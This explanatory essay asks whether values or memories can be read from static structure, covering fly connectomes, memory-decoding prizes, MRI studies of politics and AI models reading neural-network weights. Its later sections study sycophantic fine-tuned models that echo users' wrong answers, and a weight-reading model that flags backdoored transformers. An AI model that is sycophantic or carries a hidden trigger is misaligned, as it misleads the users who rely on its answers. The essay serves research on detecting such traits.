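Recording the chip's activity was not much more helpful. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, just as neurons respond to particular stimuli, but these transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors did detect the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of the methods revealed the chip's cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

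Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a microprocessor. They studied the chip only while it was starting the games, and suggest that simpler programs, such as one that repeats a single operation, would have made the experiments more informative. A neuroscientist who already suspected that the chip contained a circuit for addition might have found it. Their results therefore show the limits of these methods without a good hypothesis, not that the chip's logic is impossible to find.

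The chip also shows why goals can be hard to find in wiring. The same wiring runs all three games, because the instructions for each game are in a cartridge that the player plugs in. No analysis of the chip alone could reveal that the player in Donkey Kong is supposed to rescue someone. Brains have no cartridges, and they store much of what they learn in their synapses, but some of what directs an animal from moment to moment is in its neural activity and chemistry. For example, flies can keep walking in a chosen direction, and researchers have used the connectome to find the neurons that compare this direction with the way the fly is facing and send commands to turn. The connectome shows how the fly steers, but the chosen direction is held in a pattern of activity, which a map made from dead tissue doesn't record.

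### Reflexes or goals

So far, researchers have used connectomes mainly to predict reflexes and the functions of circuits, such as that sugar will make the proboscis extend, that a neuron responds to edges at a certain angle, or that another neuron makes escape easier. The simulation by Shiu and colleagues started with neurons that others had identified as sugar sensors and ended with a motor neuron that others had linked to feeding. Without those labels, it would show only that activity in some cells leads to activity in another.

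How much this reveals about values depends on what counts as a value. In the simplest dispositional account, a fly disposed to extend its proboscis toward sugar already desires sugar, and the simulation predicts when it will act on that desire. It also predicts how the fly weighs sugar against bitterness. The evidence is much weaker if a value has to be a goal, something the animal steers toward across varied situations. A fly with the goal of getting sugar should walk toward it, go around an obstacle, or try another way if its proboscis is stuck, whereas a reflex only produces its usual movement. None of these simulations tested whether a fly would find another way when its usual movement failed.

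The prediction about the Ir94e neurons comes closest to reading a value from the wiring. Researchers had expected these neurons to attract flies to salt, but Shiu and colleagues correctly predicted that they would discourage feeding. They did so by activating the neurons in a simulation and observing how MN9 responded, without first identifying an aversion in the wiring. They were therefore observing the behavior of a partial copy of the fly. A more complete copy, with the right receptors, modulators and body, might search for food when hungry and go around obstacles, but an observer would still have to infer its goals from what it did.

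## Looking for individual preferences and memories in fixed brain tissue

Shiu and colleagues used the wiring of one fly to predict what fruit flies in general will do. But flies differ from one another, even when they have the same genes and grow up in the same conditions. To read one fly's preferences from its structure, a researcher has to know which of the many small differences between its brain and other flies' brains affect its choices.

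### Which odor a fly prefers

Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, looked for such a difference in genetically identical flies. Each fly walked in a five-centimeter tunnel. After three minutes, the researchers piped in two odors that flies dislike, 3-octanol at one end and 4-methylcyclohexanol at the other. A fly's preference score was the share of time it spent on one side with the odors present, minus the share it had spent there before. The researchers adjusted the concentrations every week so that the average fly had no preference, so knowing the species did not help predict which odor a particular fly would prefer.

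They then killed some of the flies and examined the antennal lobe, where odor-detecting neurons pass signals to projection neurons. The two sets of neurons meet in about 50 small clumps called glomeruli, each of which receives signals from one type of odor-detecting neuron. The endings of the odor-detecting neurons contain Bruchpilot, a protein that forms a scaffold where the neuron releases its transmitter. Churgin and colleagues attached a fluorescent label to a fragment of Bruchpilot that gathers at these sites. For each of four glomeruli, they divided the total fluorescence by the volume to get a density. The experimenter who took these measurements did not know how the flies had chosen.

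With so few flies, testing every possible predictor would have produced false positives. Churgin and colleagues therefore reduced the densities to a few components, the patterns in which the flies varied most. In a first group of 22 flies, the second component predicted preference best. It mainly contrasts density in the DC2 glomerulus with density in the others, including DM2. The researchers then tested this predictor on 31 other flies.

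They did the same with neural activity in living flies, using a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises in an active neuron. They recorded five glomeruli while each fly smelled 12 odors and plain air. The second component again predicted preference best and contrasted DM2 with DC2. Flies whose projection neurons responded more in DM2 than in DC2 tended to prefer 4-methylcyclohexanol.

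| Predictor | Variance explained, fitting group | Variance explained, held-out flies | Variance explained, all flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein density | 22% (22 flies) | 7.8% (31 flies) | 8.8% (53 flies) |
| Calcium activity of projection neurons | 15% (47 flies) | 31% (22 flies) | 20% (69 flies) |

The calcium predictor passed its test on new flies (p = 0.007), but the protein predictor did not (p = 0.13). If protein density had nothing to do with preference, a sample of this size would still show a relationship at least this strong about 13 percent of the time. The protein result for all 53 flies is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it includes the flies that the researchers used to choose the predictor. On the new flies alone, the correlation was about 0.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.58, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

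These percentages are easier to judge as guesses about single flies. If scores and predictions both follow bell curves, a predictor that explains 7.8 percent of the variance names the odor a fly prefers about 59 percent of the time, and one that explains 20 percent does so about 65 percent of the time. A fly's preference also changes over time. When Churgin and colleagues tested the same flies again three hours later, the first score explained only 12 percent of the variance in the second, equivalent to guessing correctly about 61 percent of the time. No method could predict such changeable behavior very accurately. The researchers estimate that without measurement noise and drift, calcium activity would explain 46 percent of the variance and protein density 15 percent, but these estimates are very uncertain (6 to 90 percent and 0 to 74 percent, respectively).

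The calcium signal might have reflected what a fly had just smelled rather than what it preferred. To check, the researchers replayed the odor experiences of six earlier flies to 27 new ones that could not choose their odors. The same predictor explained only 1.9 percent of the variance in what these flies had smelled, so recent experience probably doesn't account for the result.

### What the predictor needed from behavior

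Churgin and colleagues could predict a new fly's odor preference from its antennal lobe without watching it choose, but only after they had watched a first group of flies choose. They learned from that group's behavior, not from the anatomy alone, which component mattered, how much it mattered and in which direction it shifted preference.

The method would still pass the test for reading a value if its predictor worked on held-out flies, because it would improve on prior expectations. But the predictor would have to be built from the behavior of similar animals, so it would be useless for a species whose choices nobody had observed. It might even have to be rebuilt for a different pair of odors. When flies chose between 3-octanol and plain air, the component that had worked for the two odors was not the best predictor. Activity in the odor-detecting neurons, which had explained almost nothing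 in the two-odor choice, seemed to explain 23 percent of the variance, though this fell to 7.8 percent without one unusual fly.

The predictor may be detecting differences in how strongly the flies smell each odor, rather than differences in preference, because DM2 and DC2 are at the first relay after the antennae. Two flies could be equally averse to strong smells and still choose differently because 3-octanol smells stronger to one of them. On the simplest dispositional account of values, these flies have different preferences, but on the causal account they may share the same aversion and differ only in what they perceive.

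To find out what could produce such differences, Churgin and colleagues simulated the antennal lobe with 3,062 neurons and the connections from a fly connectome. They made thousands of slightly different versions. When they varied the synapses onto the projection neurons, or the set of odor-detecting neurons that fed each glomerulus, the simulated responses varied much as they do in real flies, with DM2 and DC2 standing out. Varying the neurons that connect glomeruli to one another did not have this effect. The simulation supports the idea that individual preferences begin at this relay, but all the versions started from the wiring of a single fly.

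A protein map also shows only one moment, and what it shows can change. Wu, Maekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling presynaptic scaffolds using split-GFP reconstitution reveals cell-type-specific spatial configurations*, studied Bruchpilot in the part of the brain that flies use to learn about odors and found that learning temporarily altered the arrangement of the release sites. Constant light also reduced the number of Bruchpilot clusters in some of the eye's neurons. A researcher who preserves a fly's brain shortly after such an experience could mistake a temporary state for a lasting trait.

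### Flies that walk straight

Gerit Linneweber and colleagues (2020) had found a firmer link between an individual fly's wiring and its behavior. They placed flies in an arena with black stripes on two opposite sides. Flies tend to walk back and forth between the stripes, but some keep to a narrow, straight path while others wander, and each fly is fairly consistent. The researchers traced some of this variation to the dorsal cluster neurons, which connect the two sides of the visual system. Chance affects where the branches of these neurons end up as a fly develops, so the wiring is more lopsided in some flies than in others. Flies whose wiring differed more between left and right kept to a straighter path.

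When Linneweber and colleagues silenced the dorsal cluster neurons, the correlation between wiring and behavior disappeared, and when they made the wiring more lopsided, flies headed for the stripes more accurately. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone because it shows that the neurons help produce the behavior. Churgin and colleagues did not test whether changing the density of Bruchpilot changed a fly's preference.

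However, the wiring predicts how straight a fly walks toward an object, and a fly that wanders may be just as strongly drawn to the stripe but worse at steering. Churgin and colleagues list other traits that researchers have linked to small differences between flies' circuits: a bias toward turning left or right, how often a male sings during courtship, and how long a fly waits before taking off. These are all individual dispositions, but it would be a stretch to call most of them values.

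### The Memory Decoding Challenge

Individuals also get preferences from experience. In *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, Zeleznikow-Johnston imagines a fly that grew up on vanilla-scented food and asks whether anyone could tell from its preserved brain that it prefers vanilla to chocolate. Aspirational Neuroscience, a community run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, organizes the challenge, which offers $100,000 to the first group that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity.

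Hayworth is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which hopes that future technology can revive people from preserved brains. That hope depends on whether memories survive in fixed tissue in a readable form. Hayworth writes in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* that if the wiring alone is not enough, researchers will need maps that also record the important molecules.

The organizers have no precise definition of "non-trivial," but they give examples. It would be trivial to infer from large muscles that an animal exercised a lot, or from scars in the brain that it had an old injury. Working out a particular zebra finch's song from its brain would count, as would finding the route a particular rat had learned through a maze. A complete simulation that reproduced an animal's learned behavior would also win, though the organizers want the prize to be winnable without one.

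Researchers have already decoded a simple learned rule. In the introduction to a 2023 panel discussion recorded by the podcast Brain Inspired, Hayworth described experiments from Anthony Zador's laboratory. Some animals learned to go one way when they heard a high tone, and others learned to go the opposite way. By comparing the strengths of synapses that run from the auditory cortex to a deeper area called the striatum, the researchers could tell which rule each animal had learned. Hayworth calls this memory trivial because there were only two possibilities. Zador's group measured the synapses by activating them with light, so the evidence came from living tissue, not from a map of fixed tissue.

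Neuroscientists disagree about how much more a winner should have to show. In his 2019 plan, Hayworth gave a mouse's fear of a sound as an example of a simple but non-trivial memory. At the 2023 panel, a researcher who maps the hippocampus thought fear learning was too easy, because stronger synapses simply correspond to more fear. Konrad Kording, Jonas's coauthor on the microprocessor study, would be satisfied by reading a simulation of a brain but not by telling a swimmer from a dancer by their muscles, and he could not say where to draw the line between the two.

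In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recording of a later panel, several speakers wanted to measure the decoded information in bits. Knowing whether a mouse learned to turn left or right in a simple maze gives one bit. One panelist suggested teaching each of 10 or 20 mice to visit the stations of an obstacle course in a different order, then predicting each mouse's order from its brain. Six stations can be visited in 720 orders, so a correct prediction would give about 9.5 bits.

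### What stands in the way

The songbird was the panelists' favorite candidate because it offers a definite theory to test. A male zebra finch learns one song when young and sings it for life. According to the theory, neurons in an area called HVC fire one after another in a chain, and each link triggers the movements for one moment of the song. If so, a good enough map of the wiring should reveal both the chain and the song. One panelist guessed that no such chain exists. The Max Planck Institute's *Circuits of Birdsong*, which describes a project to map these circuits, acknowledges that nobody clearly understands how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviors.

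Researchers don't yet know which connections to examine to find a mouse's memory of a route through a maze. In 2025, a speaker from the audience proposed a test using place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The experimenter would reveal the spot for one cell, and the decoder would work out the spots for nine others from the wiring. Another speaker objected that place cells change their spots when the animal enters a different setting, so the wiring might reveal the spots only if the setting is known.

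Several panelists thought that a decoder would first have to learn from living animals what the neurons represent. When someone in the audience asked whether that was cheating, one panelist replied that it was unavoidable in most brain areas, but that anatomists can often do without it in flies because the path from the senses is so short. The same question applies to odor preference. If experimenters learn the code from some animals and then use it to read a new memory in another animal's fixed brain, they have decoded the memory from structure, but with a code learned from activity and behavior.

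The maps are expensive and full of errors. One speaker put the cost of correcting the software's tracing at about $1,000 per neuron. Across many brain maps, people have made more than 10 million corrections. Researchers also have very few brains to compare. Two connectomes may differ because of what the animals learned, because all brains differ, or because the software made different mistakes in each, and researchers can't tell which from a single pair. At the 2023 panel, a researcher who models connectomes said that decoding would require maps of several animals with different experiences. Panelists also said that connectomes omit molecules and other information.

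Even the basic signs of a memory are uncertain. Zeleznikow-Johnston describes a study by Choi and colleagues as showing that neurons that store the same memory form stronger connections with one another than with other neurons. But *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), by Marco Uytiepo and colleagues, found no strong tendency for neurons that had been active during learning to connect with each other. The studies used different methods, and both results could be correct. Searching a map for unusually well-connected groups of neurons might therefore miss some memories.

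A memory can also be present in the brain without affecting behavior. Sungmo Park and colleagues (2026) found "silent engrams" in mice, according to the Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award feature*. These are groups of neurons that still encode a memory, but the animal can't retrieve it because the neurons' connections have been disrupted. Someone who decoded such a memory correctly would seem to be wrong when the animal failed to act on it. The same could happen with a preference an animal learned but no longer shows.

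The prize was still on offer in December 2025, and nobody appears to have won it by December 2026. All five panelists in 2025 expected someone to decode a non-trivial memory within about five years, and some thought it might take only two. The moderator, Paul Middlebrooks, guessed 30 years or more. Some of the panelists build connectomes or the tools for making them, so they know the methods well but may also tend to be optimistic.

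### What neuroscientists believe

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed a larger group of 312 neuroscientists, some of them experts on how the brain stores memories and others from the field at large. Of these, 70.5 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features, or what level of detail, matter most.

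The median respondent gave about a 40 percent probability that someone could extract any long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain's structure. This isn't directly comparable to the 70.5 percent agreement about where memories are, which is a share of respondents, not a probability. A person can believe that synapses hold memories and still doubt that a synapse's strength can be read from preserved tissue, or that anyone could interpret the pattern.

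The survey measures opinion, and the underlying science is unsettled. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman concluded that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Some of the researchers who ran the survey also work on or advocate brain preservation. That doesn't make their figures wrong, and a median of 40 percent is not a strong endorsement.

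### Political views and the human brain

Nobody has mapped the connectome of a whole human brain, so researchers who look for people's values in brain structure mostly use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A structural MRI scan shows the size and shape of brain regions in a living person. The smallest unit of the scan is usually about a millimeter across and contains tens of thousands of neurons, so it can't show individual synapses.

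In 2011 Ryota Kanai and colleagues published a study of 90 young adults in London who had rated their own politics on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. More liberal participants tended to have more gray matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that other studies had linked to handling conflicting information. More conservative participants tended to have a larger right amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. The correlations were between 0.2 and 0.3. A classifier using both regions distinguished participants who called themselves conservative from those who called themselves very liberal about 72 percent of the time. This was easier than placing everyone on the scale, because it left out the people in between.

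Diamantis Petropoulos Petalas, Gijs Schumacher and Steven Scholte repeated the study in 2024 with 928 people in the Netherlands. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and methods before the analysis so that they could not choose the analysis that gave the best result. They again found a link between conservatism and a larger amygdala, but it was much weaker than in the original study. They found no link with the anterior cingulate cortex. The amygdala result also depended on whether they measured economic or social views, so a single scale from liberal to conservative may combine values that relate to the brain in different ways.

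Small samples can explain such a drop. If two things are unrelated, 95 percent of samples of 90 people will still show a correlation between −0.21 and 0.21. With 928 people, the range is about −0.06 to 0.06. Researchers usually report a correlation as significant only if it falls outside this range. If the true correlation were 0.07, a study of 90 people could therefore report it as significant only by overestimating it about threefold.

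In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Scott Marek and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They used data on about 50,000 people from three large projects to compare features of the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex, with measures of cognitive ability and mental health. The median size of the correlations was 0.01, and the largest that held up in a separate sample was 0.16. The typical brain-imaging study at the time had about 25 participants, and they found that in a sample that small, chance alone could shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. They did not study political views, but there is little reason to expect those to be much easier to find in a scan.

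Larger samples can establish that a correlation is real without making it useful for reading one person's values. Suppose that political views correlated at 0.16 with some brain measurement, as strong as the best result that Marek and colleagues could reproduce. If both follow bell curves, someone who used the measurement to guess whether a person was in the more conservative half of the population would be right about 55 percent of the time. Scanning a million people would measure the correlation more precisely, but it would not raise the 55 percent. Conservatives and liberals would differ slightly on average, but most of their measurements would overlap.

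A brain measurement could also predict someone's politics without revealing anything about their values. Age, sex and education are related to both brain structure and political views, and an observer can learn them without a scanner. A scan would pass the test for reading a value only if it improved on guesses from such facts. It could do that without identifying the cause of a person's views, but a prediction based on a cause would be more likely to hold in another country or generation. Linneweber and colleagues could look for a cause by rewiring flies, which researchers can't do with people. A correlation alone doesn't show whether the brain difference led to the political views, the views and the life that goes with them changed the brain, or something else affected both.

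## Reading what a network was trained to do from its weights alone

Anyone who downloads an open language model has all of its weights, whereas an MRI scan can't show a person's synapses. Missing detail therefore can't explain a failure to tell what the model values. Researchers have mostly started with the easier question of what task a network was trained to do. By late 2026 they could often answer it for small networks without running them, although some correct answers depended on knowing which tasks researchers usually choose.

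### Large weights and attention heads

The simplest method is to find the inputs with the largest weights. Each input has a row of weights in the first layer, one for each unit it feeds. If every weight in the row is close to zero, the input usually has little effect on what the network does. A common measure of a row's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For example, a row of (3, −4) has a norm of 5.

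A large weight can also mean that the input's values are small. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained a network to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The weights on the car's velocity reached 17, while those on the other inputs were no larger than 0.8. The velocity never exceeds 0.07, so it has little effect unless its weights are large. The size of the weights was therefore a clue to what the input measured.

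Transformers, the usual design for language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. If the vector x_s (a list of numbers) represents the token at position s, a head adds to position t the sum

Σ a(t, s) W_O W_V x_s,

which runs over the positions s up to t. The number a(t, s) is the share of the head's attention that goes from position t to position s, and it depends on the text. The product W_O W_V contains only weights, so it is the same for every text. A reader can use it to calculate what the head would contribute if it attended to a particular token. Let e_j be the vector for token j, and let u_i be the vector that the model uses to score token i as the next token. If the head attends only to token j, it adds roughly u_i · (W_O W_V e_j) to the score of token i. The figure is rough because the model also rescales its vectors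 and later layers change them.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and this calculation gives the following results for two of its heads.

| Head | Token it attends to | Added to the score of "A" | Added to the score of "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 |

Head 1 copies whichever letter it attends to, and head 2 raises both letters equally. A reader can find this out without choosing a text, but the table doesn't show which letter head 1 attends to. That depends on the text and on two other matrices, W_Q and W_K. The model will tend to agree with the user if head 1 attends to a letter that the user suggested, and to answer correctly if it attends to the letter of an option that earlier layers have marked as correct.

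### Comparing two versions of one model

Researchers can isolate what fine-tuning changed in a model by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show the opposite, then subtracting one change from the other. Adding the result to a model's weights can make the model more or less sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with the user whatever the facts. There is preliminary evidence that such a difference can also help detect a bad trait as it emerges during training, even if nobody has found an input on which the model behaves badly. But researchers need examples of the behavior to compute the difference, just as Churgin and colleagues needed to watch some flies choose before they could predict the choices of others.

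*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* describes a related method, which uses a statistic of each layer's weights to choose which layer to edit to reduce sycophancy. Computing the statistic requires no text, but someone must already have decided to look for sycophancy.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model generate a description of how fine-tuning changed it. The information comes from the weights, but the model has to run to produce the description, so the method is closer to studying behavior than to inspecting static structure.

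### Training a second model to read weights

Atkinson's readers could only choose among 1,000 kinds of image. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to take another network's weights as input and answer questions about them. The networks were tiny transformers, with about 2,000 weights each, that sorted four-token sequences into ten classes.

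Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach the reader to calculate a network's output for a given input. When the reader had to work through a block of several operations in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45 percent. The block adds its result to its input, and a reader that looks only at that input scores 45.1 percent, so the reader had learned to ignore the block's weights. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the reader did only the multiplications by weights and ordinary code did the rest, but this is an unusual way of running the network rather than inspecting it.

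Kabra and colleagues then trained the reader to answer diagnostic questions, such as whether any units are dead or whether the attention weights are unusually large. They had put harmless oddities in the networks used for training, but none of those networks had a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain token appears. They wanted to know whether the reader's answers would still reveal backdoors.

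On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, the reader scored 0.81, meaning that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 81 percent of the time. Its score for each kind was between 0.74 and 0.89. A simple statistic of the attention weights scored 0.93 on the kind it detected best, but only 0.45, worse than chance, on a fainter version of the same backdoor, where the reader scored 0.77.

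In a separate test with only the easiest kind of backdoor, a setting that caught 94 percent of the backdoored networks also flagged 20 percent of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5 percent of the flagged networks would have one. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader detects statistical traces of backdoors, not their mechanism. When they started its training from the version that could calculate outputs, its overall score fell to 0.73, probably because the questions were about the statistics of the weights. Feeding in every weight also becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, and large language models have many billions.

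### What single weights and neurons do

Another approach is to describe a network one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this on transformers whose training had forced 98 or 99 percent of the weights to zero. They sampled from the remaining weights, set each sampled weight to zero in turn, ran the model on a body of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters. According to one rule, a weight in a model of computer code matters when the current token is "import" or "from."

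To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight altogether raises the model's average error by 4 units, and keeping it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.5 units. The rule then accounts for 1 − 0.5/4 = 87.5 percent of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 percent of the effect, if keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply accounted for at most 25 percent, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the tokens.

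By Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary, 12 to 31 percent of the weights in sparse transformers have a short description that holds up. In their strictest test, which repeats the check on ten further samples of text, 15.0 percent of the weights passed in one sparse model and 9.6 percent in another. Only 1.5 percent passed in an ordinary dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

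This method runs the model on text thousands of times, so it doesn't use the weights alone. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and they seldom extend beyond two or three neighboring tokens. In one sparse model, a unit that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, with separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone could know every rule of this kind and still not know whether the model tries to write correct code.

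If each neuron had one main meaning, a reader with labels for the neurons could follow the weights from one meaningful unit to the next. But people usually label a neuron by looking at what activates it, so the labels would come from running the network. As Chalmers argues, finding a system's concepts is also not enough to tell what it wants.

### Giving the weights to a language model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could read weights without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text and asked which game one network, with 17,253 weights, had been trained to play. Astra had no tools and could not run the network, but it correctly answered Breakout, with 99 percent confidence.

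According to Kundu's account, Astra also recognized Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway without being given a list of candidates. It named the shape that each of three image generators draws, and identified the language, such as English or Python, that each of three small text models was trained on. For these larger models, it used code to analyze the weights.

Recognizing the games was easier than it may sound. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each input to these networks stood for one square of the game board, and that the prompt labeled the inputs with words such as "agent" and "moving objects." Three lines of code turn the norms of the first-layer weights into a heat map of the board. For Breakout, the weights for the agent form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the player's paddle moves. Goedecke thinks a person could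 recognize at least three of the four games from these maps.

Such a map does come from the weights, but it shows only where things appear in the game and which of them affect the network, not how the network responds to them. The ability to interpret weights may not be rare, since in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to do one of the examples.

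Other critics objected to how Takehi and colleagues presented the experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complained that they described experiments on raw numbers alongside experiments in which Astra wrote Python programs. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praised them for releasing complete logs but noted that some results rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems the researchers had designed themselves.

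### Games, control tasks and languages

Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and, in most of the reading tests, gave Claude three to five attempts at each network.

The first four networks played Atari games. Their input was the 128 bytes of the console's memory rather than a labeled board, so a heat map would not look like the game. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man.

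For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the bytes with the largest weights and compared them with memory maps it had learned in its own training. In Breakout, bytes 99 and 101 hold the ball's position. Kundu checked the norms and confirmed that Claude had picked out the right rows. Claude also found the important rows for Ms. Pac-Man but recalled no memory map that matched them. For Freeway, in which the player moves a chicken up the screen across a road, Claude used the output layer, where every action that includes "up" had a positive constant.

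Claude did much worse on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft, and was right in 7 of the 20 main attempts. These tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions, so Kundu added unused inputs and duplicate actions to give all the networks the same shape. This shape accidentally matched that of LunarLander, the landing task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, including those on networks with reordered units.

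Kundu tried again with a network of a different shape, which happened to match another benchmark. Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts and was right in 6 of the 20 main ones. It was right in all seven attempts where it noticed the unused inputs and in none of the other 21. In one attempt, it reasoned that an unused input never affects training, so its weights should still have their initial pattern. It counted the inputs that had lost this pattern and correctly inferred the task from their number.

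The difference between finding structure and knowing what it is for was clearest in the text models. Kundu trained three transformers to continue text one character at a time, on Python code, romanized Japanese and English. Claude received only their middle layers and could use Python to multiply matrices, but it could not run any layer. In all 15 attempts, it multiplied the heads' matrices without being told to and found the attention head that completes repeated sequences, although it often named a few other heads too. But when asked what language the model had learned, it answered English all 15 times. It gave this answer even for the Python model, after measuring signs that this model used many more characters than the others.

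### Untrained and reordered networks

A correct answer is informative only if the reader would have answered differently for a different network. To test this, Kundu included ten untrained networks with random weights. A reader that relied only on a network's shape would have named a task for these too. Claude recognized all ten as untrained, often because their weights had exactly the range that standard software uses for starting values. Its answers therefore depended at least partly on the weights, though telling trained networks from untrained ones is much easier than telling trained networks apart.

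Kundu also reordered the hidden units of trained networks. Claude named the right Atari game in 6 of 8 attempts on the reordered networks (75 percent), close to its 70 percent on the originals. In other studies, reordering units confused programs that read weights. But Claude examined the weights by row and column, and reordering hidden units doesn't change which numbers appear in each input's row or each output's column. Kundu concludes that this control was almost trivial for a reader that works this way. Reordering the inputs or outputs would have been a harder test.

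### Which model is sycophantic?

Kundu's sycophancy experiment comes closest to testing for a value. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, on questions in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. Both copies in a pair saw the same questions in the same order, but one learned to answer correctly and the other learned to give the user's answer. On 462 new questions, the sycophantic copies always agreed with the user, while the honest copies agreed with wrong suggestions 16 to 23 percent of the time.

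Claude received the weights of both models in a pair, which Kundu had randomly labeled X and Y. It had to say which model was sycophantic and where in the network the difference was. It could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run either model. Claude correctly identified the sycophantic model in all six runs, two for each pair. In the original study, Astra had failed in all four attempts.

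Claude used the matrix calculation for attention heads. The size of the differences between the models didn't show which was sycophantic and which was honest, so Claude then calculated how strongly each head copies answer labels, such as the letters A to D. In one model of each pair, some late heads copied labels far more strongly. Claude took this as a sign of sycophancy, because a sycophantic model needs to read the user's letter and repeat it. It was only 70 to 75 percent confident, because an honest model also has to output a letter.

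In six other runs, Claude could also use a tool that ran a model on texts of its choice and returned only the attention shares. It again chose correctly every time, but it named different heads. Kundu then checked all the named heads on 200 new prompts. A head passed if its share of attention to the user's suggestion was at least twice as large in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and at least 0.10 higher.

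| Evidence available to Claude | Correct model | Named heads that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 6 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 runs |
| Weights and attention tool | 6 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 runs |

The failures in the first row don't show that Claude was wrong about those heads. Claude had claimed that they copy labels, which concerns W_O W_V, but the check measured where they attend. They did attend to the suggestion about five times as much in the sycophantic models, though it still got only 0.08 of their attention. To test the claim about copying, Kundu would have had to switch the heads off and see whether the model still agreed with users. Without that test, we know that Claude picked the right model but not whether it found the cause of the sycophancy.

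Kundu gives other reasons for caution. Claude had the model's vocabulary and token vectors, which it needed to calculate which letters a head copies. Astra may not have had them. Two runs on the same pair are also hardly independent, since Claude named the same head both times. Someone guessing has a 1 in 64 chance of being right on all six runs if they are independent, but a 1 in 8 chance of being right about all three pairs.

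The honest models also did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so they didn't know the answers either. Claude was therefore only comparing a model that copies the user's letter with one that doesn't. A tendency to repeat a suggested letter is a disposition, so it might count as a value on the simplest dispositional account. It would be a goal only if the model also steered toward agreement in other situations, such as by praising a user's bad poem, but Kundu tested only questions like those used in training.

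Claude also knew in advance that one model in each pair was sycophantic, so each correct choice provided one bit of information. A choice between two possibilities is trivial by Hayworth's standard for decoding memories. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model would have no honest counterpart to compare it with, and might not know which trait to look for.

### Changing the order of the labels

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a test that separates structure from remembered facts more clearly. Ahmed trained networks with about 125,000 weights to classify small images, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights but no tools. Several of the networks had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. In the standard order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9.

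Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 for the first such network, with 90 percent confidence. It had noticed that several hidden units push outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, the vehicle classes, in one direction and the other six in the opposite direction. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing anything else about the network. Claude found the group in its new place but still assigned classes by the standard order, so all nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. For instance, it took the outputs for automobiles and trucks to be deer and horses. This was a single run, but it clearly shows that Claude read the grouping from the weights and recalled the class order from memory.

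In a different run on the original network, Claude had itself described the problem: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." But the weights contain more than that. Anyone who has the network and knows that its inputs are red, green and blue pixels can in principle work out which output a picture of a cat makes largest, and so which member of a pair is the cat. Claude did not trace the weights that far, and Ahmed notes that doing this by hand for 125,000 weights may be infeasible for any reader.

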